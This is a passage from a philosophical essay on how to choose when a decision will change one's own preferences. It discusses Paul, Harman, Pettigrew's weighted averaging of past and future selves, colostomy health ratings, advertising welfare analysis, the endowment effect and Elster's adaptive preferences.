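In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can change someone, and Friedman (2015) quotes her definitions in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*. An epistemic transformation teaches a person something she could not have learned without that kind of experience. A personal transformation substantially changes her point of view, for example by revising her core preferences. A transformative experience does both. Tasting a new food may only teach someone what it tastes like, but having a first child, Paul's main example, may also change what she cares about most.

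The epistemic part recalls Frank Jackson's thought experiment about a scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room. She knows all the physics of colour, but arguably doesn't know what it is like to see red. Pettigrew's decision about whether to adopt, ten years before his 2023 essay, illustrates the personal part. He valued the chance to give a child security and to watch someone grow up, but on balance he preferred his independence and his evenings with friends. He knew he might well come to prefer being a parent if he became one. He could not tell whether to decide by his current values, the ones he would probably acquire, or some compromise between them.

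Under standard decision theory, a person should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Paul argues that a person can't assign these values if they depend on what parenthood will be like for her. Even if she could, her preferences might change, and the theory doesn't specify whether she should use the old ones or the new ones.

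Paul's critics think she underestimates how much people can know. Some argue that looking after a younger sibling or watching a friend become a parent gives a person some idea of parenthood. Others, including Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa, argue that we can know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. They imagine a box that gives everyone who looks inside a positive experience that nobody can describe. Looking inside seems rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replies that people who decide this way are not basing their choice on what the experience will be like. She thinks authenticity requires them to assign the value themselves in personally important decisions.

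The box example shows that testimony can be enough for a rational choice, but looking inside the box doesn't turn anyone into a person who would have disliked the alternative. Moving to the farm would change Mara in this way, so she can't learn which life is better from contented farmers' reports.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, apply this difficulty to law. Giving choosers the final say may respect their judgements, and may promote their welfare to the extent that they are uniquely placed to know what makes them better off. But people may be happy with whichever choice they make about a life-changing experience, so their judgements don't identify a unique solution. Paul and Sunstein think that looking directly at welfare might settle some of these cases, despite serious questions about whether the goods involved can be measured on a common scale. An economist can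 compare the costs of Mary's two health plans in money, but there is no obvious unit for comparing a parent's love for a child with the freedom of a life without one.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that people can choose wrongly even if they would be content with either choice. She starts with a piece of reasoning that looks excellent. She could spend an evening working on a paper or seeing a film, realises that if she works she will be glad tomorrow that she did, and concludes that she should work.

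The same reasoning looks much worse in other cases. If a fourteen-year-old has a baby, she will love the child and be glad she didn't wait, but it doesn't follow that she should have a baby now. In another case, parents must decide whether their deaf baby should receive a cochlear implant, a surgically fitted device that would allow him to understand speech. Without it, he will probably become a happy adult whose deafness has done a lot to shape his friendships and character. His parents will love him as he is and won't wish he had become someone very different. Harman thinks they should still choose the implant.

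Harman considers a principle that could connect the later gladness to a reason for acting now, which she calls Reflection for Desires. It requires someone to have a preference now if she reasonably expects to have it later, expects it to be reasonable, and has no cause to think that her knowledge or judgement will be worse by then. Some philosophers accept a similar principle for beliefs. If Mara knows that tomorrow she will have at least as much evidence as she has today and will reasonably think rain 80 per cent likely, it seems that she should think so now, because she can treat her future self as an expert.

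Harman thinks that even if the principle holds for beliefs, it fails for preferences. Beliefs are supposed to be true, and the truth about a given matter doesn't change between today and tomorrow. But what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves, which does change. The parents of a deaf adult love a particular person whose character deafness helped to form. When he was a baby, they could not yet love him in that way, so they did not yet have this reason for their later preference.

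Harman thinks the parents can admit that the implant would have been better for their son and for themselves, and still reasonably be glad of the person he became. So she rejects one possible defence of the principle, that love has distorted the parents' judgement. Her argument here relies on the claim that being deaf is considerably worse than being hearing, which she acknowledges is controversial. To refute the principle, she needs only the weaker claim that it is false that the parents should prefer to leave their baby deaf. The fourteen-year-old's case doesn't depend on any view about deafness.

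Harman also discusses a case closer to Mara's. In peacetime, she might consider joining the Army Reserves. She now likes her tendency to challenge authority, but service would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and she would come to value these traits. She would then be glad she had joined. In her view, this argument for joining fails in the same way as the others, though many people would find it a good reason to join.

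In several of these cases, the person would be glad whichever option she took. If the fourteen-year-old waits, she will have a different child in her twenties and be glad of that one. If she reasoned from future gladness, she would conclude both that she should have a baby now and that she should not. She might instead draw the weaker conclusion that either choice is reasonable. Harman rejects this too, because waiting would be so much better for the girl that having a baby now would be unreasonable.

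Comparing how glad Mara would be in each case doesn't help either. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely managing, and whose whole family would be considerably worse off if she had a fifth child. If she had the child, she would love it and find the thought of its not existing unbearable, whereas she would be only mildly glad of her prudence if she didn't, so she would approve more strongly of the worse choice. Even if we could put the ratings of Mara's two possible selves on a common scale, then, the higher rating might reflect attachment to a life rather than how good the life was.

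Future gladness is still good evidence in many cases, including Harman's evening at work. Working on the paper would make things better in the ways that she should care about. This fact explains both why she should work and why she will be glad that she did, so her gladness indicates what she should do without being what makes it right. Harman thinks that this is typical, and that people may rely on the inference unless they know of something that defeats it. Her partial list of defeaters includes:

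- gladness that would be unreasonable, such as the gladness caused by a drug that makes people happy with terrible choices;
- gladness based on misleading evidence;
- gladness that comes from love for someone or attachment to them;
- gladness that comes from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

Mara should therefore ask why she would be glad. If she would be glad of the farm because she would sleep better and see more of her sister, those are benefits she already has reason to want. But her gladness gives her little reason to move if she would feel it because she could no longer identify with someone who loved theatres. This method assumes that we can judge what is better independently of what she will want. Harman notes that, for someone who thinks well-being consists in satisfied desires, having satisfied desires afterwards can itself make the choice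 right.

The same defeaters create a problem for testimony. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, a reply to Paul, Harman (2015) argues that a woman who can't imagine motherhood can still decide rationally by relying on what others say about its value. But Harman also considers the objection that parents will be unreliable witnesses because, when asked whether having children was worthwhile, they may think of how glad they are that their own children exist.

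### Who should rate life with a colostomy

Health researchers depend on testimony of this kind. A colostomy is a surgical opening in the abdomen through which waste passes from the bowel into a bag. People without one often imagine it is worse than patients report. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, investigated whether experience removes this difference. They surveyed 567 members of the public and 195 colostomy patients, including 100 who had regained normal bowel function after surgeons reversed the colostomy.

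They used a method called time trade-off, in which patients imagined that they had ten years to live and said how much of that time they would give up to spend the rest with normal bowel function (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008, *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*). Someone who would give up 30 of the 120 months rates life with a colostomy at 90/120, or 0.75. *Systematic review of health state utility values* (Jeong and Cairns, 2016) reports the ratings for each group. The last column converts these into months.

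| Group | Rating of life with a colostomy | Months given up out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Current patients | 0.84 | 19 |
| Former patients | 0.64 | 43 |
| General public | 0.63 | 44 |

Former patients rated a colostomy almost exactly as people with no experience of it did, even though they had lived both with and without one. If current patients give higher ratings because they know something that the public doesn't, former patients seem to have lost that knowledge. Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients may have relied on a theory of how the colostomy had affected their lives instead of remembering accurately.

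Another explanation is that the two groups of patients had different experiences. In *Happily hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) followed people with permanent and reversible colostomies for six months, starting a week after the operation. They expected people with permanent colostomies to adapt more fully, and reported that only this group adapted. Many former patients in the earlier survey may have known that their colostomy was temporary and never got used to it. Their low ratings could then be accurate memories of a worse time. The 2006 survey compared different people, so it can't show how one person's rating would change after a reversal.

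Patients might also give high ratings because they want to appear to be coping well, or because they use the scale differently from healthy people. Loewenstein and Ubel describe tests of both explanations with other illnesses. In a telephone survey, people with Parkinson's disease reported the same life satisfaction whether the caller claimed to represent their clinic or a university studying local residents. In another study, patients with diabetes or emphysema rated their own condition higher than healthy people did, but the two groups used the scale similarly for 26 other circumstances, from dandruff to quadriplegia. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people really do adapt.

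Even so, people who have adapted to a condition may still want to be rid of it. Colostomy patients reported moods similar to other people's, yet the median patient would give up 18 of 120 months of life to be rid of the colostomy. Many dialysis patients would give up more than half of their remaining years for normal kidneys. A health service that looked only at mood might treat an increase in paraplegia as no loss. Anyone who defers to the later self therefore has to decide whether to go by her mood or her preferences.

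The choice of rating affects how a health service spends its money. Many services measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which multiply time by a rating on which 1 is full health and 0 is death. By current patients' ratings, ten more years of life with a colostomy count as 8.4 QALYs, and restoring normal function for ten years adds 1.6. By the public's ratings, the figures are 6.3 and 3.7. Patients' ratings therefore give more weight to keeping people with colostomies alive, and less to preventing or reversing colostomies, than the public's ratings do.

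Jeong and Cairns write that taxpayer-funded services generally use the public's preferences. Loewenstein and Ubel described Britain's practice similarly in 2008, but objected that healthy people may mispredict what illness is like. Some of the arguments collected in *Whom should we ask?*, a 2020 systematic review, favor the public's ratings on the ground that patients rate their own health too highly, because they have adapted to their condition or find it hard to admit how ill they are. Whether adapting makes a preference less trustworthy depends on how the person adapted. Pettigrew points out that someone with fewer options may simply pay closer attention to what is good in those that remain.

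If patients' ratings are used to value longer lives and the public's ratings to value cures, so that each group judges the treatments that concern it most, the total benefit can exceed the years a patient lives. Suppose doctors save the life of a woman with a colostomy, giving her ten more years, and reverse the colostomy at once. Saving her life is worth 8.4 years of full health by patients' ratings, and reversing the colostomy is worth 3.7 by the public's. The total is 12.1 years of full health, although she will live for only ten. Loewenstein and Ubel argue that no simple standard based on choice or happiness alone will work, and that policymakers will have to combine the two in ways that depend on the context. If they do, they can't count both patients' ratings and the public's in full.

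## Combining the selves by weighted average or by unanimity

If neither the self before a change nor the self after it should decide alone, they might decide together. Groups whose members want different things have two familiar ways of doing this. They can balance the members' preferences against each other, or act only when everyone agrees.

### One self deciding for all of them

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares a person to a corporation. Chief executives come and go, and whoever holds the post decides on behalf of the whole. In the same way, the Mara who makes the decision acts for her past, present and future selves, so she should choose by a combination of their ratings. Pettigrew calls each self's own rating of an outcome its local utility, and the combined rating the global utility. For an outcome *s* in which selves 1 to *n* exist at different times,

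U(*s*) = α₁U₁(*s*) + α₂U₂(*s*) + … + αₙUₙ(*s*),

where U₁(*s*) is the first self's rating of that outcome, α₁ is the weight on that self, and so on. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If an option could lead to several outcomes, Mara multiplies the global utility of each by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total.

The probabilities come from her present self alone. Pettigrew thinks her other selves have no complaint about this, because all of them want her beliefs to be true, and her present beliefs are her best attempt at the truth. But they could complain if she used only her present values.

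The formula works only if all the ratings are on one scale. Pettigrew thinks people can put them on one scale by comparing differences. Mara might judge, for example, that moving would increase her liking for an evening on the farm by as much as she now prefers one dinner to another. Two judgements of this kind would fix the zero and the unit of her later self's scale. The doubts about such comparisons still apply, but we will assume that Mara can make them and that her 7, 4, 2 and 6 share a scale.

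### Two ways to average Mara's ratings

Mara's staying self rates the city at 7 and the farm at 4, and her present self agrees. Her moving self rates them at 2 and 6. One way to combine these ratings is to include both possible later selves in the group, although only one will ever exist. If *w* is the total weight on the ratings of the staying self, the two lives score

city: 7*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 5*w*

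farm: 4*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 − 2*w*.

The farm has the higher weighted average if *w* is below 4/7, and the city does if *w* is above it. With equal weights on the two sets of ratings, Mara should move to the farm.

The other way is to rate each life only by the selves who would exist in it. In the city, her present self and her staying self both give 7, so the average is 7 whatever their weights. On the farm, her present self gives 4 and her moving self gives 6. If α is the weight on her present self, the farm scores

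4α + 6(1 − α) = 6 − 2α,

which is 6 at most. The city therefore wins at every weight on her present self, including zero.

Pettigrew defends the second version. His formula averages the selves within an outcome, and he says it leaves out what they think of outcomes that don't happen. He illustrates this with two menus. On the first, the diner takes a pill that makes her love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then she gets the sorbet. On the second, she takes a pill that makes her hate both, the ice cream slightly less, and then she gets the ice cream. She would prefer ice cream after either pill, but she should obviously choose the first menu, because she loves the dessert she gets.

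With no weight on the present self, the weighted average is the same as Bykvist's proposal to score each life by the self who lives it. Pettigrew also gives weight to the self who has to choose. This can change the result in the self-defeating version of Mara's case, where she will long for whichever life she doesn't lead. The city scores 4, while the farm gets 7 from her present self and 2 from the self she would be after moving. If her present self has weight α, the farm averages 2 + 5α, so she should move if α is above 2/5, although she will then wish she had stayed.

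Mara's first case is easy for Pettigrew because her moving self never likes the farm as much as her present self likes the city. His own main example is a closer case. Aneri rates a job in conservation at 5 and a job in the police at 3, but police work would change her values until she rated it at 10. If we ignore her past selves, she should join the police when the weight on her present self is below 5/7. Mara's result also depends on the scale. If we double her moving self's ratings, the farm scores 12 − 8α, and she should move when α is below 5/8.

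### Why an average

Pettigrew's argument for averaging starts from the idea that a compromise should not be further from anyone's view than necessary. Suppose three friends rate an evening at the cinema and an evening playing darts.

| | Omar | Pepijn | Quentin | First compromise | Second compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema | 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Darts | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The second compromise is closer than the first to all three friends' ratings, so nobody has a reason to accept the first. If we plot each person's two ratings as a point on a graph, the weighted averages fill the triangle between the friends' points. For any point outside the triangle, some point inside it is closer to every friend's. Moving a point that is already inside closer to one friend's point moves it further from another's. Pettigrew shows that this holds for any number of people and options if we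 measure distance in the ordinary way, and he defends that measure by appealing to properties that he thinks any measure of disagreement should have.

This is a good argument for averaging the views of a fixed group. But Mara's two lives contain different groups, one with a staying self and one with a moving self, and the argument does not show that the two groups' averages can be compared. Pettigrew acknowledges a related difficulty in a later paper. When outcomes contain different numbers of selves, he says, requiring the weights to add up to 1 may be implausible for the same reason as average utilitarianism, the view that the best population is the one with the highest average well-being.

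The result can also depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. In another of Pettigrew's examples, he is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, who may be an introvert or an extrovert. At every stage of his life he would rate being her parent at 2 overall and not being her parent at 1, so adopting seems better. But as he learned about her character, he would come to love the trait he thought she had and dislike the other, and he would sometimes be wrong about which she had. When he scores the introverted and extroverted Sophies separately, with equal weights on his selves at three different times, adopting averages 0 and not adopting still averages 1. He replies that we should always describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves cares about. That removes the inconsistency, but it requires the decider to know what every possible later self would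 care about.

### What should set the weights

Pettigrew finds few strict rules for the weights. He offers considerations instead, most of which come from Parfit's idea that how closely two selves are connected matters more than whether they belong to the same person. A past self may deserve weight because she made sacrifices that benefit the present self. A future self may deserve more weight if she will share many of the present self's memories and beliefs, or have similar values.

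Equal weights would be simpler, but Pettigrew thinks they make it too easy to abandon one's values. Suppose a woman lives under an oppressive regime that her past and present selves rate at 2. She could campaign for a modest reform and live in a society that all her selves would rate at 4, or she could train herself to love the regime. With equal weights on a past, a present and a future self, training herself is the better choice if her future self would rate the regime above 8, because 2 + 2 + 8 equals 4 + 4 + 4. Pettigrew calls such conclusions monstrous in some cases. He suggests that we might give no weight to a self whose values are morally impermissible, and less weight to a self whose values are merely far from the present self's.

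The second suggestion is also meant to stop a later self from getting her way just by caring more. Her weight falls as her rating moves away from the present self's, and Pettigrew says the two effects balance out. Whether they do depends on how fast the weight falls. Suppose the present self rates a life at 4, the later self rates it at 4 + *d*, and the later self's weight is 1/(1 + *d*). The average then stays below 5 however large *d* becomes. But if her weight is 1/(1 + √*d*), the average has no upper limit, and when *d* is 100 it is about 13.

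### A test for nudges

Sunstein and Thaler's "as judged by themselves" standard leaves open whether to ask people before a nudge or after it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, argues that asking at both times solves this problem only if we ask about global utilities. By his test, a nudge is legitimate if the person's global utilities favour it both before and after. He compares two people whom a government might nudge to adopt a child.

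| | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Both would keep their present ratings if they didn't adopt. The unhappy parent prefers parenthood at both times, so the nudge would pass a test that used local utilities. But adopting would take her from a life she rates at 120 to one she would rate at 12. If her present self has three quarters of the weight, the global utility of parenthood is ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is less than the childless life's 120, so the nudge fails.

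With the same weights, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 for the happy parent, against 12 for the childless life. She will also favour parenthood afterwards, so the nudge passes. This is surprising, because Pettigrew introduces the case, before giving any numbers, as one in which the nudge seems illegitimate. The government would be steering someone towards a life she doesn't want, knowing that it will change what she wants. The nudge passes because her later rating of parenthood is so high, though with these weights any later rating above 24 would have been enough.

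The test assumes that officials can find out how people weigh their selves. Pettigrew suggests looking at what people say and at their past choices. Someone who says she can't recognise herself in the parent she would become probably gives that self little weight. Many people have never thought about the matter and have no weights to discover. For them, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only if there were strong evidence that the weights they would set, both before and after it, would favour it. If a government could nudge people towards ends they would not have set for themselves, it would be shaping its citizens' values, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. He objects to the government having that power, even though the citizens might well endorse their new ends on reflection.

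By this test nobody may nudge Mara to the farm, because before the move its global utility can't exceed 6. But suppose her adviser's persuasion would lead her to rate farm life at 30. The farm then scores 30 − 26α, which is more than the city's 7 unless α, the weight on her present self, is over 88 per cent. An adviser can therefore make a move pass the test, even when its benefits wouldn't justify it, by making her love the result more.

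Pettigrew's limits on the weights don't fully prevent this. A love of orchards is not morally impermissible in itself, and reducing the weight of distant values helps only if the weight falls fast enough. In the book, Pettigrew counts desires caused by a drug or a knock on the head as impermissibly formed. He leaves open whether a dying atheist's wish for a priest, which comes from fear, is also impermissibly formed. Tastes that Mara acquired through persuasion would raise the same question.

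The simplest answer is to give a manipulated self no weight, so that nobody can justify manipulation by its success, but this would also hide some of the harm. If the manipulation left Mara miserable on the farm, ignoring her later self would make the move look better than it was. When deciding whether to manipulate her, it seems better to count her later suffering against doing so but to ignore her later approval, because the manipulation would produce that approval whether or not the farm was good for her. Once she is living on the farm, people deciding how to treat her have no such reason to discount what she enjoys.

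### Objections from reviewers

In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Susanne Burri (2022) objects that the theory gives little practical guidance because it leaves the weights almost entirely open. Her example is Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that when he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, but the formula supports this only if Fernando gives enough weight to his present self, which it doesn't require. Pettigrew's further considerations favour the present self, because its values and memories are closest to those of the person choosing. But Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will want to give to charity when she retires, and for her the same considerations favour the portraits.

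Burri thinks that Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her later self because that self's values are morally better. Pettigrew can accept this, since he never claimed that his list of considerations was complete. But if we can add any reasonable consideration to the list, the considerations largely determine the answer and the formula adds little. Burri also doubts that other work in decision theory can do much better. Pettigrew could add that the formula sometimes settles a case whatever the weights are, as it does for Mara once her ratings are on a common scale.

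In a review of Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Strohmaier (2021) suggests that readers may want more than the book's three pages on higher-order utilities, which are ratings of one's own values and include meta-preferences. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more. Pettigrew rejects a theory that lets such wishes decide the matter, because they could then veto everything else a person values. He could still give them some influence. In his later paper, each self rates a whole history of the world, including how her values develop in it. If Mara dreads becoming someone who doesn't care about the theatre, her present self can give the farm a 1 instead of a 4. The dread then gets only the weight given to her present self, which may be too little for someone who thinks people have a special authority over which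 values they acquire.

### Advertising judged by old tastes and new

The unanimity rule avoids the problem of weights. An intervention counts as an improvement only if every relevant self prefers its result. The rule uses only each self's ranking of the outcomes, so it requires no common scale. Economists have used the rule to judge advertising, and researchers have since proposed a version of it as an objective for AI systems.

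Economists who assume that tastes are fixed find it hard to say whether persuasive advertising is wasteful. If an advertisement makes people want a product more, they seem to gain by buying it, but only according to tastes that the advertiser gave them. In *Advertising and Welfare* (1978), Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman proposed judging the result twice, by people's tastes before the advertisement and by their tastes after it. If the two judgments agree, we don't need to choose between the old tastes and the new ones.

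Suppose a firm sells a computer game that costs nothing to copy. Without advertising, it can sell *x* thousand copies at a price of 10 − *x* pounds. It earns most by selling 5,000 copies at £5, which brings in £25,000. An advertisement raises what people will pay to 12 − *x* pounds. The firm now earns most by selling 6,000 copies at £6, which brings in £36,000, so it gains if the advertisement costs less than £11,000.

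The money players spend on the game is a loss to them and an equal gain to the firm, so it cancels out of the total. The total is therefore the value of the extra 1,000 copies to the people who get them, minus the cost of the advertisement. Those copies are worth between £4 and £5 each by the old tastes, or £4,500 altogether, and between £6 and £7 each by the new tastes, or £6,500 altogether.

| Cost of the advertisement | Change in the firm's profit | Total benefit by old tastes | Total benefit by new tastes |
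|---|---|---|---|
| £4,000 | +£7,000 | +£500 | +£2,500 |
| £5,500 | +£5,500 | −£1,000 | +£1,000 |
| £8,000 | +£3,000 | −£3,500 | −£1,500 |

The firm would buy all three advertisements. The cheapest is acceptable under both standards, the most expensive under neither, and the middle one under only one.

Dixit and Norman's general result concerns how much a firm will choose to advertise. Let *p* be the price, *x* the quantity sold and *c* the cost of making one more unit. Suppose the firm spends a little more on advertising, d*A*, which raises sales by d*x* and the price by d*p*. Its profit changes by

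dΠ = (*p* − *c*)d*x* + *x* d*p* − d*A*.

By the new tastes, the extra units are worth *p* each to the people who buy them, so the total benefit changes by

d*W* = (*p* − *c*)d*x* − d*A* = dΠ − *x* d*p*.

The term *x* d*p* is the extra money that buyers pay for units they would have bought anyway, which is a gain to the firm but not to society. A firm that maximises profit advertises until dΠ is zero. At that point d*W* equals −*x* d*p*, which is negative if advertising raises the price. By the tastes people had before any advertising, the extra units are worth less than *p*, so the welfare loss is larger. By both standards, then, the firm advertises too much, and a small reduction would be an improvement. Dixit and Norman extended the analysis from a monopoly to markets with several firms.

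The result assumes that the advertisement changes tastes but gives people no useful information or direct enjoyment, and that a pound counts equally whether it goes to a buyer or to the firm's owners. It also requires advertising to raise the price, because if advertising lowers the price, the last term changes sign and the conclusion no longer follows.

In 1979, Franklin Fisher and John McGowan objected that Dixit and Norman had left out an important effect, which is that advertising that changes tastes may also change how much satisfaction people get from what they buy. They thought we should compare people's satisfaction before the advertising, judged by their old tastes, with their satisfaction afterwards, judged by their new ones. Before the advertisement, the game in the example was worth £12,500 more to its buyers than they paid for it. Afterwards, by their new tastes, it is worth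 £18,000 more than they paid. On this comparison the players gain £5,500, although they lose if both situations are judged by the old tastes alone or the new tastes alone, because the price has gone up.

Dixit and Norman replied, in essence, that this requires comparing levels of satisfaction between two different sets of tastes, and that people's purchases give us no way to do so. Suppose, in the example, that the advertisement works by making people ashamed not to own the game. They will pay more for it, and £18,000 still correctly measures how much better off they are with the game, at that price, than without it. But being without it is now worse than it used to be, so they may be less satisfied overall than before, and their purchases would be the same whether or not they were.

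Fisher and McGowan wanted to score each outcome by the tastes people have in it, as Bykvist does with Mara's two lives. Such a score may measure what matters, but it needs a common scale for different tastes. Dixit and Norman's method doesn't need one, because it compares outcomes using only one set of tastes at a time.

### Where unanimity gives no verdict

Mara's present self prefers the city and her moving self prefers the farm, so neither moving nor staying is a unanimous improvement on the other. The same is true in the self-defeating version of her case, where her present self prefers the farm and her moving self prefers the city.

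This doesn't mean the two lives are equally good. If they were, a small improvement to the farm would make farm life the better choice. But suppose the farmhouse gets a new roof, so both selves rate farm life half a point higher. Her present self still prefers the city by 7 to 4.5, and her moving self still prefers the farm, so neither life becomes the better choice.

In practice, people often treat the absence of a verdict as a reason to leave things as they are. Mara would then stay in the city. But if she had grown up on the farm with a farmer's tastes, and moving to the city would have given her city tastes, the same practice would have kept her on the farm. It favours whichever life she already has, so it can produce lock-in even though no self has more authority than another.

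The unanimity rule can also be wrong when the selves agree. Pettigrew's unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after she adopts, so adopting counts as an improvement under the rule, even though it would leave her with a life she hardly values. We can see the mistake only by comparing her 120 with her 12, which is the kind of comparison the rule was supposed to avoid.

### Moving by steps that each self approves

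Someone who would refuse a large change may still accept a series of small ones, if each step changes her tastes enough to make the next one attractive. Her approval of each step shows progress only if the steps can't lead back to where she started. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, in *Notes on Endogenous Change of Tastes* (1971), studied a consumer of two goods whose tastes depend on what she consumed in the previous period. If habit makes her reluctant to give up what she is used to, she can't return to her starting point through a series of steps that she prefers at the time. Her changing tastes then have a stable long-run ranking behind them, and every step she approves moves her higher in it.

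We can check this in a simple case. Suppose Mara spends *a* hours a week at the theatre and *b* hours gardening, and judges any change by

*a*₀ ln *a* + *b*₀ ln *b*,

where *a*₀ and *b*₀ are her hours in the previous year. The more time she has spent on something, the more she minds losing it. For any positive numbers, *a*₀ ln(*a*/*a*₀) is never greater than *a* − *a*₀, and the same holds for *b*. So if a change looks better to her, it must increase her total hours of theatre and gardening. Since each approved step raises the total, no chain of them can return to an earlier point.

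Suppose she starts with 8 hours of theatre and 2 of gardening. She will refuse to switch to 2 hours of theatre and 9 of gardening, but she will give up half an hour of theatre for a little more than half an hour of gardening. A year later she minds the loss of theatre less and will accept a similar offer. Twelve such steps can take her to 2 and 9, and by then she would refuse to go back. The unanimity rule cannot rank the two ways of life, because each self prefers the one she is used to. Yet approved steps can lead from the first to the second and not from the second to the first.

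The result depends on how habit works. If a year of theatre made Mara tired of theatre and a year of gardening made her tired of gardening, she could happily swap one for the other every year and keep returning to where she started. The result also depends on there being only two goods, which she can vary by small amounts. In Bykvist's cycle of three lives, described earlier, a person in life A would prefer C, a person in C would prefer B, and a person in B would prefer A. She would also be glad of each move afterwards, so the selves before and after each move both approve of it, even though the three moves together bring her back to A.

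Even when the steps can't circle back, the long-run ranking shows only where a person can be led with her consent. Mara's adviser could choose the size and order of the offers so that she accepts each one and ends up with a life she would have refused outright. Nobody would have asked her about that life while she was still able to refuse it.

### When the law shapes the valuation

Both the unanimity rule and the method of small steps need a starting point, and in public policy the law partly determines that starting point. Sunstein (1993), in *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law*, argues that giving someone a legal right can make her value it more than she would if it belonged to someone else. Officials who later ask how much people value the right are measuring an effect of the law they want to assess.

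His evidence is the endowment effect, the tendency to value things more when one owns them. In one experiment, researchers gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, and let them swap. Of the people who started with a mug, 89 per cent kept it. Of those who started with chocolate, only 10 per cent swapped it for a mug. In a third group, who were free to choose either, 56 per cent took the chocolate. In a survey about a threatened duck habitat, hunters said they would pay $247 on average to prevent its loss, but would demand at least $1,044 to accept it.

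Suppose draining the habitat would be worth $600 per hunter to a developer. If the hunters have a right to the habitat, they will ask for more than the developer will pay, and it survives. If the developer has the right to drain it, the hunters won't pay enough to stop him, and it disappears. Under either law, an economist who used people's stated valuations would conclude that the right already belonged to whoever valued it most. This conflicts with part of the Coase theorem, which implies that when bargaining costs nothing, people will end up using a resource the same way no matter who first has the right to it. Sunstein points out that this prediction assumes fixed preferences.

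The hunters' two figures don't prove that owning a right changes what people want. Someone who owns more is richer and may demand a higher price for that reason. People may also ask for a high price as a bargaining tactic or because they fear regretting a sale. Sunstein accepts that such explanations leave preferences unchanged but doesn't think they are sufficient. He reports that the gap between buying and selling prices sometimes shrinks as people gain market experience, though it rarely disappears.

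If the law does change how people value the habitat, the unanimity rule can't settle who should have the right to it. Draining is worth more than the habitat by the valuations people have when the developer holds the right, but less by those they have when the hunters hold it. Leaving the existing law in place would favour whichever side it already protects. Sunstein argues that a government can't avoid the choice by staying out. If it lets a railway pollute the air, for example, it has given the railway a right to pollute, because the law will stop the neighbours from using force against the railway or seizing its property as compensation.

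## When the way a preference was formed counts against it

Averaging and unanimity both count each self's preferences regardless of how they were formed, but some preferences may not deserve to count. If the adviser had hypnotised Mara into loving orchards, few people would give that love the same standing as one that grew over years of planting trees. On this approach, a preference's standing depends on its history, whatever its date or strength. We can call a change of preference legitimate if the process behind it doesn't discredit the resulting preference.

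### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes, declares them sour and stops wanting them. *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) introduced the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that change to fit what is available. If welfare consists in satisfied preferences, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't make him worse off. But he stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them. Elster argues in the book's title chapter that this makes it hard to justify keeping the grapes from him by citing what he wants.

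In a preface to a later edition, the philosopher Richard Holton distinguishes two complaints about adapted preferences. The first is that if preferences adapted without limit, people would be satisfied whatever a government did, so their preferences couldn't guide it. Mara's self-endorsing case has the same structure. The second is that satisfying an adapted preference isn't good enough, because the fox in the fable would have done better with the grapes. This is a claim about what is good for him, and it needs a defence if he has lost the taste for them. In the usual version of the fable, he wrongly believes the grapes are sour, and tasting them would correct him. A fox who knew they were sweet and no longer cared for them would not be making a mistake.

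Elster objects to only some of the ways people fit their desires to their circumstances. A Stoic or a Buddhist may decide to stop wanting what she can't have and work on herself until she succeeds, which Elster calls character planning. She has a meta-preference for desires she can satisfy, whereas a drive changes the fox's desires "behind his back". Elster discounts the fox's new preference because the fox had no control over how it arose. Elster also thinks people can easily overrate their power to plan their characters. Trying to be spontaneous, for example, is self-defeating.

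The line between the fox and the Stoic is hard to draw exactly. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, considers three ways Elster draws it. Elster sometimes describes the fox's change as purely causal, but the Stoic's change has causes too. Elster also describes the fox's change as unconscious, but most preferences form unconsciously, including the desire to sleep at the end of the day. And he says meta-preferences guide the Stoic, but a meta-preference can also be an adaptation to a lack of options.

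Colburn proposes that a preference lacks independence when its explanation is covert, meaning that it could explain the preference only while the person is unaware of the explanation. The fox can't think "I find these grapes sour because I can't reach them" and go on finding them sour for that reason. The Stoic's preference is independent because she can openly say why she gave up wanting wealth. On this account, not knowing why one has a preference doesn't by itself make it lack independence. If Mara learns that she likes the city because her grandmother lived there, she can accept the explanation and go on liking the city.

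In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replies that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed this way. At the least, the argument has a gap when applied to welfare. Even if covert influence shows that the fox didn't decide for himself what to value, it doesn't follow that grapes would still be good for him.

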